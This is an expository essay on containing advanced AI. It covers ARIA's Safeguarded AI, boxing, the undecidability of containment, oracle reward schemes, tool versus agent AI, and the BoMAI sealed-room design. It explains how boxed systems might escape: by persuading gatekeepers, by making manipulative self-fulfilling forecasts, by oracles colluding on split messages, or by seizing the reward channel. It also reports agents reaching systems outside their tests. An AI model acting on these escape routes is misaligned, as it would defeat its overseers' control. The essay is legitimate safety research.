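The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put some of this into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple compared powerful AI to uranium, which is dangerous by itself but useful inside a well-designed containment vessel. An AI would work in a container and produce something smaller, such as a program or a small neural network that does one job, along with a proof that it met its specification. People would check the proof before using the product.

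ARIA originally planned three kinds of work. Theorists and programmers would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had started this third kind of work. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build international agreement to use powerful AI only through such a "gatekeeper".

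In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA later dropped the second phase of the physical-world trials too, though it let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped the phase because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

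Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. This is a large change in purpose, because a verified firewall could stop an attack by a dangerous AI but wouldn't make that AI safe or stop anyone from building it.

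The programme has produced more theory than software so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that the programme uses to combine different kinds of models. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said that a thesis of several hundred pages on the theory was due in September, and that programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many users build them together. Outsiders could not yet try any world-modelling tools, but he expected useful ones by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. One application team, at the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

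The cybersecurity work has more to build on. In her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann points to a US military research programme that produced verified helicopter flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. AI may greatly reduce this labour. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, though only 44% and 27% in two others.

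ARIA invited bids for £20 million of cybersecurity funding and has chosen eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It asked teams to work in eight-week cycles, with an independent team attacking what they build. This will test whether the specifications cover the attacks that matter, which a proof can't establish.

Ammann warns that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. In another of her examples, researchers used AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Somebody has to notice what a specification leaves out, which is much harder for "don't harm anyone" than for a compression program.

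Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, still thinks his original plan is technically feasible, but he no longer believes its political premise that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI in this way. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and hopes that a larger number of well-behaved ones will use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against the rogue systems.

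His hope depends on most advanced systems behaving well without a proof that they will. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. In the later interview he put his overall risk estimate below 5%. He based much of this on his own conversations with recent models, evidence he said he couldn't pass on to anyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

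## Boxing and the limits of confinement

Dalrymple's plan to keep a superintelligence in a container is a form of boxing. A designer who relies on a box doesn't have to know whether the system's goals are good, but must build a barrier that holds and still get something useful out through it.

A box restricts an AI system's outputs and inputs. Outputs include anything the system can use to change the world, such as motors, network connections and the text it shows to people. Restricting them limits what the system can do directly. Inputs are whatever it can learn from sensors, data or conversation, and restricting them limits how well it can plan.

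The outward flow of information is easy to measure if the system can only answer yes or no, because *k* answers allow it to send 2ᵏ different messages. A laboratory that wants it to pick one of 1,024 candidate drugs needs ten answers. A 1,000-character report would let the system choose among more messages than anyone could review in advance. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) credits Yampolskiy with the idea of allowing only yes-or-no answers, and warns that the most secure method could make the AI useless.

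Bostrom classed boxing as one of several kinds of capability control, which designers can combine. Besides boxing a system, they can give it incentives to cooperate, weaken it by using inferior hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it crosses some boundary. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of this part of his book, notes that it may be hard to weaken a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and that a strong AI may infer a lot from very little information.

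### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest kind of box in *The Singularity* (2010). He assumed that people would want to check that a new system was benign before giving it free access to the world. He thought a system with a robot body was especially risky, because it could injure people and might compete with them for space and energy. He therefore suggested creating the first systems in virtual worlds simulated inside a computer, where they could act freely while people watched how they behaved in many settings.

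Ideally, such a simulated world would be "leakproof". Its designers would choose its laws so that nothing a system did inside could open a way out. The systems might build more intelligent successors, generation after generation, without leaving the simulation.

Chalmers then argued that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". Suppose a simulated engineer is designing a battery in a world whose physics matches ours. If nobody looks inside, the seal is perfect, but nobody gets a battery or finds out whether the engineer is benign. Once somebody looks, information has left the simulation, and what that person does next depends partly on what the engineer did.

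The argument can be put in terms of probability. If *b* and *b*′ are any two ways the system might behave, a perfect seal requires

$$P(\text{what people do} \mid b) = P(\text{what people do} \mid b')$$

People can benefit from a boxed AGI only if they learn something they can use by observing it, and its behaviour then affects the outside world through them. A designer can narrow this channel, but closing it would remove the benefit of the system.

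People will also decide whether to give the system more access, and a system that understands them may be able to influence that decision. Informal role-plays, in which one person played the AI and another its gatekeeper, suggested that a human gatekeeper can be persuaded to let the AI out. Chalmers expected that a system far more intelligent than people would escape if it wanted to and could communicate with them.

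For this reason, he also wanted to control what information reached the systems. The builders should not talk to them or give them information about people, including human texts. They should also remove quirks and signs of design from the simulated world. Some information would still get in, because the world's design would reflect the people who made it.

Current practice falls far short of what Chalmers asked for, because a large language model learns a great deal about people from its training text before anyone can put it in a box. The box can still keep the model from learning about its present operators.

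He concluded that a leakproof world was an unattainable ideal for a superintelligence but still worth approximating for earlier systems. At first, people could observe these systems without giving them control over anything outside. If the systems seemed helpful, people could allow limited communication, and later connect them to physical devices and let them see their own code.

Virtual worlds also have drawbacks. The host computer limits how fast a system can run, and simulating an entire physical world in detail would take enormous computing power. It would take less to give the world simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, much as video games do. Systems that examined their simulated bodies would then find no brain, and Chalmers thought they would probably conclude that mind and body are separate. They would also find it harder to enhance their own minds, which would give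 people more time to study them. If the systems might be conscious, he thought switching off the simulation could be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead.

### The undecidability proof

Chalmers's plan requires someone to judge correctly whether a system is safe to release. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether any algorithm could always make that judgment correctly. They start with the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program run on a particular input will eventually stop or run forever.

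Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted, running forever if the procedure predicted it would stop and stopping otherwise. The procedure would therefore be wrong about this program.

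The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. Assume that a procedure called Harm can determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. It always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, carries out some harmful action.
3. Running *T* harms nobody, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
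4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether *T* stops:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T(I)\ \text{halts}$$

5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, *T* might check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to determine whether such a number exists. A harm checker would have to settle that question before it could judge this HaltHarm.

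To extend the proof from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, is complex enough to include any program's input. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver, a simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given its number of internal states. In 1989, researchers found a five-state program that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state programs would run forever, so nobody could be sure of the winner. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed the 1989 program as the winner in 2024, 35 years after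 its discovery. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states would be harder than judging a five-state program.

### Checking one program instead of all programs

The busy beaver result also shows that people can settle a particular case even though no general method settles every case. This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. Engineers only have to judge the program they build, so they can choose one they know how to check and write it in a way that makes checking easier.

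CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A machine could in principle outperform people at every task they routinely face without doing so, because those tasks aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

Developers may not want to give up that flexibility. Much of the usefulness of the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine comes from their ability to write and run new programs. But these agents also run under time limits, which remove the source of the contradiction. If a program can run for at most a million steps, an overseer can find out whether it stops within that limit by running it in isolation. The overseer would still have to predict how the program's output would affect people.

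The result also depends on the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that blocks a machine's actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A box that let nothing out would fail this test, even though it would cause no harm. An overseer who blocked every doubtful case would also fail, although Guaranteed Safe AI allows its verifier to do this. The proof therefore rules out a perfect filter for all possible programs, but a cautious designer does not need one.

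Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods can help and could, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They also accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they doubt it can work for a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, which would need powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language.

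CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and can have unintended consequences. These seem better reasons than the halting problem to doubt that people could judge a superintelligence. The proof assumes that someone has already defined harm precisely, which would be difficult even if every program were certain to stop.

### Confinement in practice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had reached real computer systems outside their test environments. These incidents show that a developer can be wrong about how isolated a system is, and that such a mistake can affect people who had nothing to do with the test.

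These incidents are weaker evidence about purpose-built boxes. The developers were measuring what agents could do, which requires giving them tools and something to act on, and Anthropic said its evaluations had been misconfigured. Someone designing a box for a dangerous system would start with as few channels as possible. The incidents make it harder to assume that developers would set up such a box correctly, though they don't show that it would fail.

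### Why a box is only a supplement

Bostrom treated capability control as a short-term measure. *Superintelligence 20*, a later summary in the same reading group, describes his view that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. Confinement can reduce the damage if they get those motivations wrong, but it can't replace good goals in a system that will eventually act freely. Sotala and Yampolskiy held a similar position and wanted confinement as a first line of defence.

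Some reviewers of Bostrom's book thought he made controlling AI look harder than it is. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested that people could simply cut the power to a dangerous AI, by shutting down the power station if necessary. This might work if people noticed the danger in time and agreed to act. A box can help with both by keeping the system in one known place, but overseers whom the system has influenced may not see it as dangerous.

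Even a box that never failed would leave open how the system inside leads to a good outcome. *Superintelligence 13* observes that boxing may merely stall a superintelligence, and that an unconstrained AI could overtake the boxed one as soon as somebody else was less careful. Suppose five organisations each have a boxed superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of letting it out or building another without a box. The chance that at least one of them does so is

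$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

in the first year, and about 93% within five years. Better boxes would lower the 10% for the organisations that used them properly, but would do nothing about an organisation that chose not to use one.

Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". Chalmers wanted to open the box in stages if the system behaved well. Under Yampolskiy's rule, nobody has to judge whether the system is safe, but somebody has to enforce the confinement indefinitely, including on competitors. Chalmers's plan lets people benefit more from the system, but they have to judge its safety correctly, and good behaviour inside the box might be a pretence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter seek a different kind of assurance by combining a sealed room with a proof about the incentives of the system inside.

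According to the reading group's summary, calling boxing a delay may be too pessimistic. A controlled AI, handled in the right way, might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared people's goals, or it might at least help people reach a more stable situation. In Omohundro's scaffolding plan, for example, limited systems help people design and check more powerful ones. A boxed system that supplied only new medicines would save lives but leave the next careless project just as dangerous. A boxed system would do more for safety if it helped people build a successor they had good reason to trust, provided they could check its advice and its answers didn't manipulate them.

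## Oracle AI and how to reward its answers

The builders of an oracle leave one channel open in its box for its answers. Whether that channel is safe depends partly on what the oracle gains by giving one answer instead of another. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong later helped devise two reward schemes meant to remove an oracle's motive for manipulating people.

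### The oracle and its safeguards

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes safeguards that builders can add to a sealed box. Some limit what the oracle can do, while others are meant to detect misbehavior or shape its goals.

People can limit the oracle by restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and by resetting it after every run so that it can't carry out a long plan. Withholding information from it helps less, because it can learn a lot from the questions.

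To catch an oracle misbehaving, people can put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. If the oracles differ enough, they are unlikely to settle on the same lie. People can also check a random sample of an oracle's answers. The companion paper suggests that checking 1,000 answers would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. If all 1,000 were right, people could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers were wrong. But a hostile oracle might need only one false answer to do harm. If it hid one lie among a million answers, a sample of 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including that lie.

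The companion paper argues that work on the oracle's goals is likely to bring more progress, because these should be much easier to specify than the goals of an AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give a free agent different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Programmers would still have to turn that description into code. For example, they would need a definition of the oracle that covers slightly altered copies and groups of programs that together do the same work.

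People are another weak point. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five role-plays and persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three, although each gatekeeper would have earned $10 by refusing. An economy might also come to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody would dare to switch it off.

### Why accuracy can be a reason to interfere

Rewarding an oracle for accurate answers may be unsafe because an answer can change the events it describes. A prediction that does this is called performative.

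Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base their rewards on proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule gives the highest average score to an oracle that reports its honest expectation. A common one is minus the squared error. If *F* is the price of a share next month and *o* is the oracle's forecast, the expected score is

$$E[-(F-o)^2] = -\big(E[F]-o\big)^2 - \text{Var}(F)$$

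Var(*F*) measures how much the price varies around its average. If the forecast can't affect the price, the oracle can improve only the first term, which it does by announcing the expected price. If people read the forecast and react to it, the oracle can influence both terms.

Suppose the price will be 100 if nobody reads a forecast. If traders do read one, the price will be 30 + *o*/2:

| Forecast that traders read | Price that follows | Squared error |
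|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 400 |
| 80 | 70 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose an oracle rewarded for accuracy forecasts a share price of 60, and 60 is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that is still correct after people have read it. The oracle gets a perfect score, while shareholders lose 40 a share. Nobody who checks the oracle's record will find an error, because the forecast is true.

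The second term rewards the oracle for making the world more predictable. Suppose another share is equally likely to end at 80 or 120 if traders read an ordinary forecast, but a forecast of 10 would start a panic and drive the price to exactly 10. The honest forecast of 100 will be wrong by 20 either way and score −400, while a forecast of 10 will score 0.

Even a harmless-looking change to the scoring rule can alter what the oracle does. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe that works for any strictly convex function *g*:

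$$S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$$

If *g*(*o*) is *o*², the score is 2*oF* − *o*², which equals *F*² minus the squared error. An oracle that can't affect the price will give the same forecast under both rules. But in the first share example, where the price is 30 + *o*/2, the new score is 60*o*, so the oracle announces the highest price it can.

An oracle that tries to maximize its score over many questions might also manipulate users into asking easy questions, or simplify and control the part of the world it has to predict. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists these among Bostrom's concerns. Such an oracle might try to get more computing power too.

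Whether a trained predictor would do any of this depends on how its developers build and select it. The threat is clearest if the system searches possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score. Competition could have a similar effect without any search. A firm that keeps whichever forecasting program has the best record might keep one whose forecasts come true because people believe them.

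### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give such an answer. Its owners could remove the motive by always shutting it down before anyone read its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a useful one.

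The counterfactual oracle gets its reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually it receives zero reward and shuts down, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally a random event *E*, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F,o)$$

where *I_E* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since only erased answers count and nobody reads those, *o* can't affect the *F* that determines the score. The best answer is therefore

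$$o = E[F \mid E]$$

which is the expected price if nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of erasure in the first share example. If the oracle announces 60 and an erasure happens, the price is 100 and the squared error is 1,600. Announcing 60 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −1,600 = −16, while announcing 100 has an expected reward of 0, so the oracle announces 100. It also has no reason to write an answer that would persuade people to free it, because its episode ends before they read the answer.

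But traders who read the forecast of 100 will see the price end at 80. The oracle predicted what the price would have been without its forecast, but traders may need to know what the price will be now that they have read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this in a small experiment in which a simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. During training, the network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones.

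A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and this can still be just what people want to know. If a health ministry learns how many people would catch a disease in that case, it knows roughly what it has to prevent. But the public may judge the oracle by how often its published forecasts come true. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) models people who decide whether to trust forecasts of group behaviour based on past accuracy. People like that might stop listening to the oracle because its warnings had helped prevent the outcomes it forecast.

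The design has other costs and conditions:

- **People must sometimes do without the answer.** If an erasure hides a flood warning, nobody gets the warning. At a 1% erasure rate, an oracle that learns only from erasures would also need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 lessons.
- **The automatic scorer must be able to judge the answer.** A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer has been erased.
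- **The scorer must resist manipulation.** An oracle that could corrupt the scorer would have the same motive as any other reward hijacker.
- **Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.** In the share example, the first oracle could foresee that traders would read the second oracle's forecast of 100, which would make the price 80. It would then answer about 80 instead of 100.

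The oracle can answer several questions at once if its reward is the sum of their scores. It can also pick the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability. But it is poorly suited to questions whose answers matter only because people act on them. If someone asks for the best plan to end a famine and the plan is erased, there is no result to score unless an automatic process carries out the plan.

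### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle's answers are always read, but it has to choose them from a fixed list *L*. If none of the listed answers would lead to its release, the oracle can't escape by answering. One answer carries at most log₂ |*L*| bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 options. To choose the list, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. However, they can't measure that length, and the number of bits doesn't measure how much harm an option can do. For example, an oracle choosing among 1,024 candidate drugs needs only 10 bits to select one with a terrible delayed effect.

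Suppose the list contains shares, and the question is which one will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where *r*(*o*) is the chosen share's final rank. With five shares, the best earns the oracle 1, the third earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must optimize only for the reward for its current answer. If it also optimized for the rewards for later answers, it could give a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together.

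Because people read every answer, the oracle can still make its own forecast come true. If naming any of the five shares made it the week's winner, the oracle could name any of them and earn the full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The question about shares qualifies if one share would win by a wide margin and naming a share adds very little to its price. Somebody has to know roughly how people will react to the answer before deciding that a question qualifies.

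Some answers are hard to judge even once the outcome is known. If a foundation asks which research project is most likely to succeed and funds only the one the oracle names, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which makes many more questions possible but rewards the oracle for choosing projects that will impress the judges, who may not notice that an impressive result is wrong.

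Using several oracles is also risky. Suppose people are confident that 5-bit messages are safe but need one of 1,024 answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Splitting the answer this way is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. For example, if they were looking for a leaking pipe, the first oracle could name one of 32 streets, and a crew could confirm that water was escaping there before the second oracle named one of 32 houses.

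If two oracles each supply half of a code for a chemical formula, people might be unable to check either half by itself. The oracles would then get their rewards only after people had read the combined answer, so each could contribute half of a dangerous 10-bit message. They might do this without communicating if each could predict what the other would write.

### What language models add

Developers already do something like counterfactual training when they pretrain language models. The text a model has to predict already exists, so no prediction can change it. When people use the model, however, they read what it writes and act on it.

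*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, where each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's. Making the world easier to predict would help both equally, so neither would gain. This wouldn't work if the predictors colluded or if one understood the world much better than the other. In a discussion of the proposal, its author doubts that training only on cases where predictions have no effect can create the right incentives for cases where they do. The author suggests that developers might be able to use safely controlled settings to train a short-sighted predictor not to influence outcomes through its predictions.

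The experimental evidence on this is only indirect. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave language models financial prediction tasks and found that telling a model how people would use its output changed the output. They did not test whether a model would try to move a price, but their result is a warning for anyone building a counterfactual oracle from a language model, because the oracle's answers might depend on how its users describe the task.

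Predictions about AI may also affect AI systems through their training text. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* cites work in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack rewards. This can happen even if no model seeks a high score, because people write the predictions and developers train models on them.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, favored building a system with no goal, which would avoid the problem of how to reward an oracle. In a critique of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky (2012) argued that even a Friendly AI whose design 100 outstanding experts had checked would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He thought a system with no goal, which he called a tool, would be much safer.

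His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. It has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then explains the calculation and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries out the action.

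Karnofsky objected that earlier writers on oracles had pictured an agent trapped in a box. A tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone about the answer. He argued that tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since nearly all software could run this way. If a tool needed more data, it could explain why, and people could decide whether to collect it.

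Yudkowsky replied that the second step is much harder than it sounds. The full explanation of a chess program's move is a search through an enormous number of positions, which no user could follow. A tool that proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer might be unable to give a reason that any biologist could verify. It would have to choose what to tell people, and its designers would need a rule for making that choice, which brings back the problem of rewarding an oracle. A rule that rewarded accurate beliefs could lead the tool to recommend a plan with a bad but predictable result, while one that rewarded good results could lead it to tell a useful falsehood.

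He also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval. Cars correct skids without waiting for the driver's permission, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it was the obvious one or that it would make Friendly AI specialists unnecessary.

I think Yudkowsky was right about the explanation step, though his argument is strongest for plans that people can't check and weak for answers they can check easily, such as the factors of a number.

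### Why tools became agents

Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. One reason is that human supervision slows tools down. If a supervisor takes up half the time needed for each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the supervisor causes a larger share of the delay and has less to contribute. People also lose the skills they need to check a system they have come to trust.

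His other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source should learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so in principle the best agent would do at least as well as the best tool. But developers might not find that agent or be able to control it.

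Branwen also objects that even Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, Google Maps, makes performative predictions. The program only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. If it sends everyone down the same side street, it can create a jam there.

Karnofsky answered the argument from competition by saying that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent to gain power would not use a theory of Friendliness either. He wanted security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) later developed another alternative to the single agent, in which general intelligence comes from a wide range of AI services.

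*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats these claims as forecasts to check against events. Karnofsky did well on the first stage. Chatbots of the early 2020s could discuss almost any subject, though nobody had given them a utility function to maximise in the world. This should have surprised anyone who thought such broad ability required an agent.

But developers then did what Branwen had predicted, adding scaffolding to the same kind of model to let it act. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents were rewriting their own code in 2025, and in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems outside their tests. His claim about intelligence is less clearly supported, because these models learned much of what they know by predicting text before anyone let them act.

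A pure predictor can also imitate an agent. Branwen writes that the danger of planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. A system may still produce an agent's plans when asked, even if its developer never wrote an instruction to act.

Karnofsky thought tools were practical because programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. The same separation makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. In a comment on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described doing this routinely. He or she first wrote a program that answered a question, then, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. The security measures Karnofsky wanted would now have to cover anyone who can run a capable model and write a short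 program that carries out its suggestions.

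## A boxed, short-sighted learner by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter

An oracle's builders try to reward its answers in a way that gives it no motive to manipulate anyone. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a relative of AIXI, instead works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it gets before the door opens. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call it the first algorithm they know of for a general intelligence that eventually has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Their proof that it loses this incentive depends on assumptions, which are the main thing to debate.

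### The room and the door

BoMAI works in episodes of *m* steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the same room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The operator is there to score tasks that need a person's judgment, such as proposing a research agenda, rather than to act as a guard. A program could score simpler tasks.

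In the earlier hijacking example, the agent earned a reward of 80 for 100 steps of honest work and 90 for seizing the reward channel. Suppose the same agent is in the room, and the 100 steps are one episode. It can't affect anything outside unless the operator leaves. If it spends 10 steps persuading him to leave, it gets no reward for the other 90, so its total is 0. Even if it could do its job while persuading him, it would earn only 8. It could instead work to the end and plant an idea for the operator to act on later, but it would still earn 80, the same as without the idea.

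So power outside the room adds nothing to BoMAI's score. This makes BoMAI indifferent to the outside world, which is a weaker property than benevolence.

The sealed room and the short horizon depend on each other. Even a short-sighted agent might take control of its reward within the episode if it had an internet connection. If the agent in the sealed room were far-sighted, it would give up a reward of 80 in one episode to get 100 in every later one.

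Cohen and colleagues also sketch a design for the room, in which the operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete shells. There is a near-vacuum inside each shell and a Faraday cage around the outer one. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

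### How the agent plans and learns

Before each episode, BoMAI picks the world model *ν* that is most probable given its history *h*. It then looks for the policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, that would earn the most in that model:

$$\hat\nu = \arg\max_{\nu}\, w(\nu \mid h), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_j\Big]$$

Here *w*(*ν* | *h*) is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of model *ν* after the agent updates on everything it has seen. Unlike AIXI, BoMAI uses the single most probable model instead of averaging over all of them, and it counts reward only up to the end of the episode.

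An agent that learned by trying things at random could do damage, so BoMAI learns from a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses all the actions. The probability of this is

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\; \eta \cdot IG\}$$

where *η* is a constant and *IG* is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects to learn about the world and about the mentor's way of acting if the mentor takes over.

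Suppose BoMAI considers two hypotheses equally likely, and an episode with the mentor would settle which is true. The expected gain is 1 bit, so with *η* = 0.2 the mentor takes over with 20% probability. If the agent were already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain would be about 0.08 bits and the probability would fall to 1.6%.

### What the agent learns in the limit

The results about BoMAI's intelligence need prior support, for the mentor's true policy as well as for the true world. Cohen and colleagues then prove that the mentor becomes less and less necessary:

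$$E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_{\text{exp}}(i)^2\Big] < \infty$$

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Its expected gain in an episode is at least the probability that the mentor takes over times what the agent would then learn. That probability is proportional to what the agent would learn, so the expected gain is at least proportional to the probability squared, and the sum of the squares over all episodes must be finite. The theorem doesn't imply that the mentor ever stops taking over. If the probability in episode *i* were 1/*i*, the sum of squares would be finite, yet the mentor would take over about 14 times in the first million episodes and continue to do so ever more rarely.

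They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would. If *V* is the expected reward for episode *i*, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\big(V^{\text{BoMAI}}_i - V^{\text{mentor}}_i\big) \ge 0$$

They call the agent's intelligence human-level in this sense. They expect it to do far better, since it would draw every available conclusion from what the operator showed it. An agent given enough data about cancer might suggest treatments that its mentor would never have found. This is their speculation, and the theorem supports only the comparison with the mentor.

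The agent also learns to accurately predict the consequences of actions that it or the mentor would take, but it may remain wrong about plans that neither of them tries.

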